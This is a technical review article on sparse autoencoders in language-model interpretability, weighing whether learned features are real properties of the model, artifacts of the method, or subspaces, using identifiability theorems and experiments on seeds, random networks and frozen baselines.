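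They also allowed for noise. If the reconstruction error never exceeds a small ε, each recovered direction differs from the true one by at most a constant times ε. This guarantee no longer holds above a certain error. For example, suppose two features have perpendicular directions and each appears alone with strength 1. A single direction halfway between them can be used to reconstruct both, with an error of 0.71 each time.

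Spare directions weaken the guarantee too. If a dictionary for the nine-feature grid has 11 directions, the theorem guarantees only that it contains at least seven of the nine features. When each feature belongs to more combinations, each spare direction reduces the number of guaranteed features by more.

Almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the spark condition. Checking whether a particular matrix satisfies it is NP-hard, however, so no known method does this efficiently for large dictionaries.

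### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* extends these results to language models. Its postulate is that a model's activation on any input x is exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

where A contains M directions of length 1, and z(x) lists the strengths of M features. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero. These features are the atoms of the theory. The directions must also satisfy

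‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

for some fixed γ greater than zero. This is stricter than the spark condition because it also prevents very different lists of strengths from producing nearly identical activations. The motivation is that features should be accessible. From a model's representation of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", one should be able to recover that it concerns tennis, names both players and describes an event in England.

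Hillar and Sommer compared A only with dictionaries of the same width and sparsity. Theorem 1 of the atomic theory also compares it with dictionaries of other sizes. Assume that every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, and consider only dictionaries that satisfy the γ condition and reconstruct every activation exactly. Then:

- A dictionary with M directions that uses at most K per input must be A itself, apart from the order.
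- No dictionary, however wide, can use fewer than K directions on every input.
- A dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

For example, if a model has M = 100,000 atoms and combines at most K = 50 at a time, even a dictionary of 99,999 directions needs at least 2K = 100 of them for some input. The proof links each atom to the directions in the smaller dictionary that rebuild it. If every input used fewer than 2K directions, each atom could be paired with a different one of its linked directions, so the dictionary would have at least M directions, but it has only 99,999.

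Theorem 1 does not show that A is unique among wider dictionaries. A dictionary with more than M directions can contain all the atoms plus some invented combinations of them, and still reconstruct every input with K directions. Nobody knows M for a real model, so nobody can tell whether an SAE is wide enough to do this.

AI systems helped to prove the theory's theorems, and the proof-checking language Lean has verified them. Any doubt therefore concerns the assumptions.

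### The recovery principle

An SAE may be far too narrow to hold every atom, and it reconstructs activations imperfectly. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, deals with this situation. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary of width m, add up the frequencies of all the atoms that would not fit:

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

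If the dictionary's average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its width, it recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms of smaller ones and add rarer ones, so that they recover a growing prefix of the ranking.

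The guaranteed prefix can be short. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m and the number of guaranteed atoms is proportional to √m, so making the dictionary four times as wide only doubles that number. If frequencies fall more slowly than 1/i, the theorem does not guarantee a growing number of atoms. Simulations in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees, which suggests that a stronger theorem may be possible.

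But why would a small dictionary hold atoms at all, when it could save space with mixtures of them? The theory's answer compares a dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would then need a second invention, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. The vocabulary now has two words, just like one made of "tree" and "sidewalk", but it is worse at describing anything else:

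| Scene | Words needed with "tree" and "sidewalk" | Words needed with "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and sidewalk | 2 | 1 |
| Tree alone | 1 | 2 |
| Sidewalk alone | 1 | Impossible |

The last scene is impossible because the strengths cannot be negative. The only word that includes a sidewalk also includes a tree, and no word removes the tree.

Someone who hardly ever saw one without the other would still do better with the invented words. Theorem 2 therefore assumes that whenever an atom is active, any other given atom has at least some fixed chance of being inactive.

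Hierarchies violate this assumption, since a text about jazz is always also about music. Theorem 3 covers families of one parent atom and two children, where a child is active only if its parent is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents that are active on the right inputs for all three, but it does not guarantee their directions. Let u be the parent's direction with strength s, and v the child's direction with strength t. For any λ of zero or more,

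su + tv = (s + λt)u + t(v − λu)

Both sides describe the same activation with two latents that are active on the same inputs, but the child's direction changes from v to v − λu. If u and v are perpendicular and λ is 2, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.45. Comparing decoder vectors at the usual threshold of 0.7 would count the old and new child latents as different features.

The theory leads to three predictions:

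- Many latents in a small SAE have counterparts in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs contain both parent and child features, so a parent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return when it grows further.

### The assumptions in practice

Song and colleagues worked out what a TopK SAE must do for Hillar and Sommer's theorem to apply. It must use at most k latents per activation, which it does by design, and reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. It must also pass a round-trip test, in which decoding a k-sparse list and encoding the result returns the original list. Passing this test for every list implies the spark condition, because an encoder cannot return two different lists for the same activation. Researchers can measure the reconstruction and round-trip errors, but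 they cannot check whether the data include the necessary combinations of features, because the true features are unknown.

Exact sparsity is harder to establish for the model than for the SAE. A TopK SAE returns at most k latents whether or not the activation is a sum of k features. Some researchers doubt that it is, because concepts such as the days of the year can form curved shapes in activation space. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* replies that the strengths of twelve month-related latents are enough to reproduce the curved shape that dates form, so the shape does not by itself rule out atomic features.

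Reconstruction is far from perfect in practice. Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. At 65%, the typical error is 0.59 times the typical spread of the activations (the square root of 0.35). That is not far below 0.71, the error at which one direction could replace two in Garfinkle and Hillar's example. The recovery principle allows for the error from rare atoms that a narrow dictionary leaves out, but it assumes that the activations are exact sums of atoms.

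Theorem 1 unrealistically requires every combination of K atoms to occur. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, far fewer than 10¹⁰⁹. The recovery principle needs far fewer combinations, but it requires the strengths of the active atoms to vary over their whole range. All-or-nothing features would violate this condition. If "pet" and "cat" always appeared together at the same two strengths, their sum would be a single fixed vector, and one latent could represent it perfectly.

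The theorems on recovery also require the SAE's sparsity, k, to match the model's, K. Theorem 2 assumes, for simplicity, that exactly K atoms are active on every input, although a complicated sentence presumably involves more features than a simple one. Simulations suggest that a k somewhat different from K still works, but a researcher who doesn't know K can't directly tell whether k is close enough.

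Training also has to come close to the best possible dictionary. The problem is not convex, so an optimizer can settle in a poor solution, and Hillar and Sommer left open when training gets close enough. The recovery principle requires only a loss within some factor of the best, but nobody can calculate the best loss for a real model. C is proportional to this factor, so if an SAE's loss is at most four times the best possible instead of twice, an atom must be twice as common for the theorem to guarantee its recovery.

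Reaching the best possible loss would also require an ideal encoder, one that can search as long as necessary to find the right sparse list for each activation. An SAE's encoder works in one step and cannot search. Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as an advantage because they worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations. If they are right, a sparse dictionary could be unique and still contain features that the model does not use.

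### Explaining seed differences and splitting

Anyone who holds that features belong to the model has to explain why SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share as few as 30% of their latents. The postulate may be false. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* acknowledges that its Theorem 1 is so strong that one might take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

Another explanation is that the recovery principle applies to every dictionary with a low enough loss, whatever its seed. Two such dictionaries must both contain the atoms that are common enough, but they can fill their remaining space with different rare atoms or different mixtures. Song and colleagues add that when an SAE has more latents than there are features, several latents may fit the same feature about equally well, and different runs may settle on different ones.

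Proponents of this view also have to explain feature splitting. A narrow SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a wider one has separate latents for digits and letters in base64 and none for base64 as a whole. If the list of features keeps changing as the dictionary grows, it is hard to tell which list belongs to the model.

The atomic theory attributes splitting to molecules, which are latents that combine several atoms. For example, a parent atom for pets might have two children, cats and dogs, with every pet mentioned being one or the other. If the SAE has one latent for these atoms, its best direction is mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog", and it is active for every pet. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent covers all pets. With three, the SAE can represent each atom separately, and the general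 pet latent returns. A k that is too small can prevent this separation at any width, because "pet plus cat" uses one active latent where the separate atoms would use two.

Molecules could also explain why similar latents often point in similar directions. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the atomic theory is right, all three probably include an atom for San Francisco, which an SAE with enough latents and a weaker sparsity penalty should separate out.

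*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that greater width is enough. An L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the latents, and molecules reduce that total. Suppose the "pet" and "cat" directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1. Two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a molecule, a single latent along their sum, has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the penalty favors the molecule however many latents are available.

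More generally, Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under this objective never contains a latent that is active only when another latent is active. A "cat" latent cannot coexist with a general "pet" latent, so the "pet" latent has to split. In the limit of extremely wide dictionaries, the splitting continues until each ray of data has its own latent. Splitting in such an SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the parent feature.

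Theorem 3 does not contradict this, because it limits how many latents are active but does not penalize their total strength. But the comparison limits what follows from the atomic theory. Even if a model has a definite feature for pets, the objective can determine whether any SAE of any width has a latent for it.

The theory can also accommodate almost any disagreement between SAEs, because M and K are unknown and one can blame a dictionary that is too narrow, too wide, too sparse or poorly trained. Such explanations would be less convincing if two SAEs with low loss and a suitable k differed on features that appear often in their training text, because the recovery principle would have failed where it should be most reliable.

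## The view that the method makes the features

Disagreement between SAEs is easy to explain if the features were never in the model. On this view, an SAE divides activation space in a way that is useful to researchers, but it doesn't list what the model uses. The forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Features of the activations help explain the statistics of a layer's output, and they are the only features an SAE's loss rewards. Features of the model are the ones its computations rely on.

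Suppose the activation for the word "banana" can be described both as a single banana direction and as a sum of directions for yellow, sweet and curved. One later part of the model might use the banana direction to recall where bananas grow, while another uses the yellow direction to predict a color. Both descriptions fit the activation, but neither covers everything the model does with it. A commenter on *activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected that researchers could notice such structure in the activations alone. The author replied that structure can be present without the model using it, but agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

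Neuroscientists have met the same problem. They can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding and calls SAE features "underdetermined" as mechanisms, because an SAE's decomposition of a model's activity is not unique.

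The case for this view is that many different explanations fit the same network equally well, and that SAEs produce plausible features even when there is little to find.

### Two sparse codes for one activation

The loss of an SAE is nonconvex, so different training runs can end in different dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even two researchers with the same dictionary can disagree about which latents are active.

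Their Theorem 3.2 constructs a dictionary with the following property. Take any continuous encoder that uses at most k latents per activation, where k is at least 2. There is then another continuous encoder, also limited to k latents, that gives exactly the same reconstructions but uses different latents on some inputs. The only requirement is that the reconstructions make some use of a particular plane, in which the dictionary has four directions:

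d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, κ)/√(1 + κ²), d₄ = (κ, 1)/√(1 + κ²)

Here κ is any number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, then d₃ is about (0.89, 0.45) and d₄ is about (0.45, 0.89), so

(1, 1) = d₁ + d₂ ≈ 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄

Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active latents each, but they share no latents. A researcher who read the labels of each code's active latents would get two unrelated descriptions of the same activation.

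The theorem is consistent with the uniqueness results of Hillar and Sommer, because a dictionary with four directions in one plane violates their spark condition. The theorem also allows negative strengths, which most SAEs do not. Rebuilding the activation (1, 0) from d₃ and d₄ takes 1.49 of d₃ and −0.75 of d₄. In an ordinary SAE, the two pairs are therefore interchangeable only for activations that lie between d₃ and d₄. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs learn them.

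The same paper contains a reply. Let z be any list of strengths whose nonzero entries belong to latents that are active on at least one of two observed inputs. Nelson and colleagues require that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. The example fails this test if the data use both pairs of latents, because the list (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75) is far from zero but its reconstruction is approximately zero. Unlike the spark condition, this one covers only combinations of latents that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate how well an SAE satisfies it. Theorem 3.6 shows that if two SAEs satisfy it, reconstruct well and see varied enough data, their directions and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. When Nelson and colleagues formalized the proofs in Lean, they found that their original assumption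 about the variety of the data was too weak, and replaced it.

Their experiments show how far real SAEs are from this ideal. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and matched the latents one to one. The matched directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.81. But of the latents that were active in either SAE on a given input, only 40% were active in both. Each SAE used 40 latents per input, so about 23 were shared. Part of the difference must come from the directions, which were similar but not identical, so the problem in Theorem 3.2 doesn't explain all of it.

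Nelson and colleagues also built an SAE meant to be more consistent. It allows negative strengths, penalizes violations of their condition and refines its code in five steps instead of one. On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, two training runs agreed on 99.7% of active latents. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs tested, but agreement was only 38%. The highest agreement there was 63%, for a simpler SAE whose only change was to allow negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in poor solutions. Someone who thinks the method makes the features could equally suspect that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, are not sums of definite features. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

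### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers often answer doubts about a latent by intervening on it and checking that the model's behavior changes as expected. But more than one explanation can pass the same causal test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

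They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. Finally, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. A group counted only if changing its values always had the same effect as changing the matching step in the algorithm. They found 159 ways to match groups of neurons to steps, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score on this kind of test would therefore not show whether the network computes XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", for instance.

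The 85 circuits draw on only six hidden neurons, so they must overlap a good deal and are not 85 unrelated explanations. But larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These experiments did not involve SAEs, and a network that learns one logic gate has a lot of spare capacity. A language model has to do many things with the same neurons, which might rule out most of the alternative explanations. Some evidence supports this, since the number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more gates at once, up to four. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large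 models, where an exhaustive count is infeasible.

Having several explanations isn't always a defect. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a researcher who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But finding out which features the model really has requires a unique explanation.

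### Features in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. In one of its examples, a simple probe could use the activations of a language model with random weights to tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

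Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights were all random, but with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
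- a model with random weights except for the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the activation and kept 32 latents active per token. They then sampled 100 latents per SAE and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. To score a description, they marked tokens in new examples and asked a language model to use the description to judge which examples had the latent's active tokens marked. The model's accuracy shows how well the description captures when the latent is active, with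 chance accuracy meaning the description is useless.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar too. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. In Pythia-1B, even an SAE with two latents per dimension and four active at a time got interpretability scores close to those of the full-size SAEs, although its reconstructions were clearly worse.

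The latents of the random and trained models differed more than their scores did. In the random models, many latents each responded to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers", "small" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

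A random network can produce readable latents because it passes on structure from its input. Suppose each input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

A random linear layer changes the features' directions but not which features are present or how strong they are, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could also sparsely reconstruct the outputs of a random two-layer network with a nonlinearity. The result was nearly as strong when the inputs were pure noise, which suggests that random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it.

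These SAEs therefore did find regularities in the activations. A random model's activations contain information about which token the model received, and a latent for the word "tasks" reflects that information. The regularity comes from the text and the architecture, because the model has learned nothing. This is a feature of the activations in the Apollo post's sense. In a trained model, a readable description is not enough to tell whether a latent reflects what the model learned or only the input it received.

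The scoring method may also explain part of the result. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accept the results but think the automated pipeline partly explains them. Heap and colleagues mention a different result for chess-playing models, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Important chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input, so a random network has less sparse structure to pass on.

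An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current title emphasizes the metrics, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active, to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

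When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the rarest features appeared in about one activation in 300,000 and the most common in one in 16. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

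This result shows that explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. It is weaker evidence that no right features exist. The artificial data had definite features, and sparsity should have been enough to identify them, because any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. TopK's success with equally common features confirms that training can find them. The failures of the other three therefore seem more likely to result from imperfect tools than from a lack of true features, which is how someone who thinks features belong to the model would explain them.

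The test is also unusually hard. The compressed sensing estimate given earlier implies that reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes a small multiple of 102 dimensions (20 × ln(3200/20) ≈ 102), and the space has only 100. Gemma-2-2B, the open language model that the researchers studied next, has 2,304 dimensions at each layer. Even if it had 73,728 features with 160 active at a time, the figure corresponding to 102 would be about 980, which leaves more room. However, the artificial features occurred independently of each other, and the correlations in real text could make recovery harder.

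### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could not fully learn. They made three versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights. Training adjusts the thresholds for activity and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

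They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. They evaluated the SAEs on reconstruction and on three tests that researchers often use as evidence that latents are meaningful. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then predicted which of 100 texts would activate it. For probing, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most useful latent. For causal editing, they replaced some of a word's latents with those of another word, so that the model would, for example, place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others alone.

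For the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline did this well on everything, however:

| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
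| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse on editing. The editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. The frozen encoder was also much less interpretable, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each measure, across both models and two types of SAE, with three seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on causal editing. Training clearly helps, but its advantage on probing is often small. Outside layer 12 of Gemma, the editing results are hard to interpret because every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would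 score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. Because even the trained SAEs do little better than that, a tie with a random baseline is weak evidence that training makes no difference to editing.

One objection is that these baselines are only half random. A frozen decoder has random directions, but its encoder still learns when to use each of them, and could learn to activate a latent only on texts about deadlines. An interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, not on the direction it adds, so there is no reason to expect a random direction to lower it. With a frozen encoder, the size of the dictionary probably helps, because a few of its tens of thousands of random activity patterns will correlate with almost any concept, and one is enough for the probe.

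The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest of the three and also the least random. Its minimum cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, but turning it as far as allowed toward that feature can raise their cosine to about 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)). By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. The researchers calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within reach of any latent, but that is the chance of a latent pointing exactly along the feature. Partial alignment is easy and may be enough for these tests.

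This objection does not explain everything. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the largest possible alignment with a new feature fell to about 0.31. Explained variance dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Ordinary SAEs may also depend heavily on their starting directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of the decoder directions hardly moved. If directions near their random starting points are good enough for reconstruction, the loss does little to push an SAE toward the model's own directions.

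### What random controls can show

If an SAE trained on a random model scores as well as one trained on a real model, the score does not depend on what the model learned. Similarly, if an SAE with random directions scores as well as an ordinary one, the score does not depend on the SAE having learned the right directions. Either result shows a flaw in the score, but the features of the trained model may still be real. The paper on the frozen baselines likewise presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

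They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE also train all three baselines on the same data, put them through every test that supports the claim, and repeat the comparison with several seeds where possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a wider range of controls, such as randomizing a single block of the model, rotating its activations at random or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Randomizing one block can help show whether a feature depends on what that block learned or was already present in its input.

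Some tests pass these checks. The spread of activity over tokens distinguished trained models from random ones, and Li's output test rejected every match with a random direction. But the case against the standard metrics is strong. Good reconstruction, a readable description or a successful single-latent probe is not enough to show that a latent belongs to the model.

The stronger claim, that the method creates the features, remains unproven. If SAE directions were all close to random, two SAEs with different seeds would share almost none of them. Even if two soft-frozen latents turned as far as they could toward the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.36 (0.6²), well below the usual threshold of 0.7. The 30% overlap between ordinary SAEs is low, but near-random directions cannot explain it, so something in the activations must make those latents similar. That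 could still be something in the text that the model merely passes on, since two SAEs trained on the same random network might also share a latent for the word "tasks".

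## The view that subspaces are real but single directions are not

The middle position is that SAEs from different training runs learn the same subspaces even where they learn different single directions. The proposed reason is that a model represents some concepts in small regions of activation space with two or more dimensions, and each run learns different directions within them.

Statisticians know this ambiguity from independent subspace analysis, a method for separating mixed signals whose sources come in groups. According to *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, the data determine each group's subspace but determine the sources within a group only up to an invertible transformation.

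### Features with more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) say a feature needs several dimensions, or is "irreducible", if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would split into independent parts. Dog breeds would split into parts that never occur together, because a dog of one breed is not also of another. A circle doesn't split either way, since its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other and are both nonzero almost everywhere.

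Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder vectors and examining what each group reconstructed alone. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. But few of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 were this easy to interpret, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

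Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

At layer 8, they compared the SAE's plane with one they had fitted directly to the activations. Interventions in the SAE's plane put the new answer ahead of the original by 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores), compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the SAE's plane gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane left the two answers level. The plane that a group of latents spans can therefore be robust, whether or not the individual latents are real features of the model.

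### Two dictionaries for one circle

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that disagreement between seeds is unsurprising when a concept has a curved shape. Several sets of latents can capture the shape equally well, and training from different starting weights can lead to different sets.

Suppose a concept fills a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and a TopK SAE can use two latents for each point. One training run places three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. For any angle θ between 0 and 120 degrees,

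(cos θ, sin θ) = a·d₀ + b·d₁₂₀, with a = (2/√3) sin(120° − θ) and b = (2/√3) sin θ

Both strengths are zero or more over this range, and the same formula, rotated, covers the rest of the circle. Another run places its latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which works equally well. For example, the point at 30 degrees is

1.15·d₀ + 0.58·d₁₂₀ = 1.15·d₆₀ + 0.58·d₃₀₀

Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbors in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match at the 0.7 threshold. But both runs span the same plane and reconstruct every point exactly. PW-MCC would be a perfect 1, because it ignores sign and each latent points in exactly the opposite direction to one in the other run.

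Hillar and Sommer's theorem recovers single directions from planes that meet along a line. Such planes arise when features occur in different combinations. The two coordinates of a circle always occur together, so there is no such line, and the theorem does not determine which run is right.

The example is also a worst case. If each run rotated its three latents by a random angle, they would fail to match only about a quarter of the time. Four evenly spaced latents would always match, because every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. So circles alone can't explain the low overlap between real SAEs, but regions with more dimensions could, because in ten dimensions a random direction has less than a 1% chance of matching any given latent.

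Whether the runs tie also depends on the objective. An L1 penalty depends on the total strength of the latents, which is 1 for a point on a latent and 2 for a point midway between two latents. If the data cluster at certain angles, the penalty is lower when the latents lie at those angles. TopK doesn't penalize total strength, so the runs still tie.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a related ambiguity in real models. In a middle layer of GPT-2, 97% of the variance lies along one direction. TopK SAEs reconstructed this direction from about 65 latents that pointed only partly along it, and each run used different latents. As a result, of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most, only 6% had a match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty raised the share with a match to 95% and left the reconstruction almost unchanged.

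This supports the idea that different latents can reconstruct the same feature. But the feature here was a single, well-defined direction, so a mismatch between latents does not show that the underlying feature has several dimensions.

### How SAEs divide up curves

Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for concepts such as temperature, color and years form smooth curves and surfaces. An SAE could represent such a shape with a few latents that are active together and span the whole region containing it, or it could tile the shape, with each latent covering one part.

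The five types of SAE they trained instead spread each shape over many more latents than it has dimensions, and the latents covered overlapping stretches of it. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active on years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade. The number of latents covering a shape also depends partly on training. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs could slightly lower their loss on an artificial circle by covering it with more latents, each active less often.

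Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that the decoder directions agreed only weakly, but the latents' responses agreed strongly when the inputs all came from one of these shapes. They conclude that SAEs share geometric structures rather than individual features. This evidence is limited because, as they point out, any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their arrangement. The agreement could therefore come from the activations, regardless of which latents the SAEs learned.

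### Seven spokes or a ring?

The weekday circle may be a poor example of a feature without preferred directions. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a weekday's activation around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The model was least sensitive to small changes along seven spokes, one through each day.

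Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday on the circle, which suggested that the positions between days represent time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

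If activations occupy only seven spokes, an SAE can give each day its own latent and use one at a time. This resembles the pentagon with one feature present at a time, where sparsity determines the directions. The days of the week, the best-known multi-dimensional feature, would then fit the view that single directions belong to the model. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are inherently discrete, and that continuous concepts such as color may behave differently.

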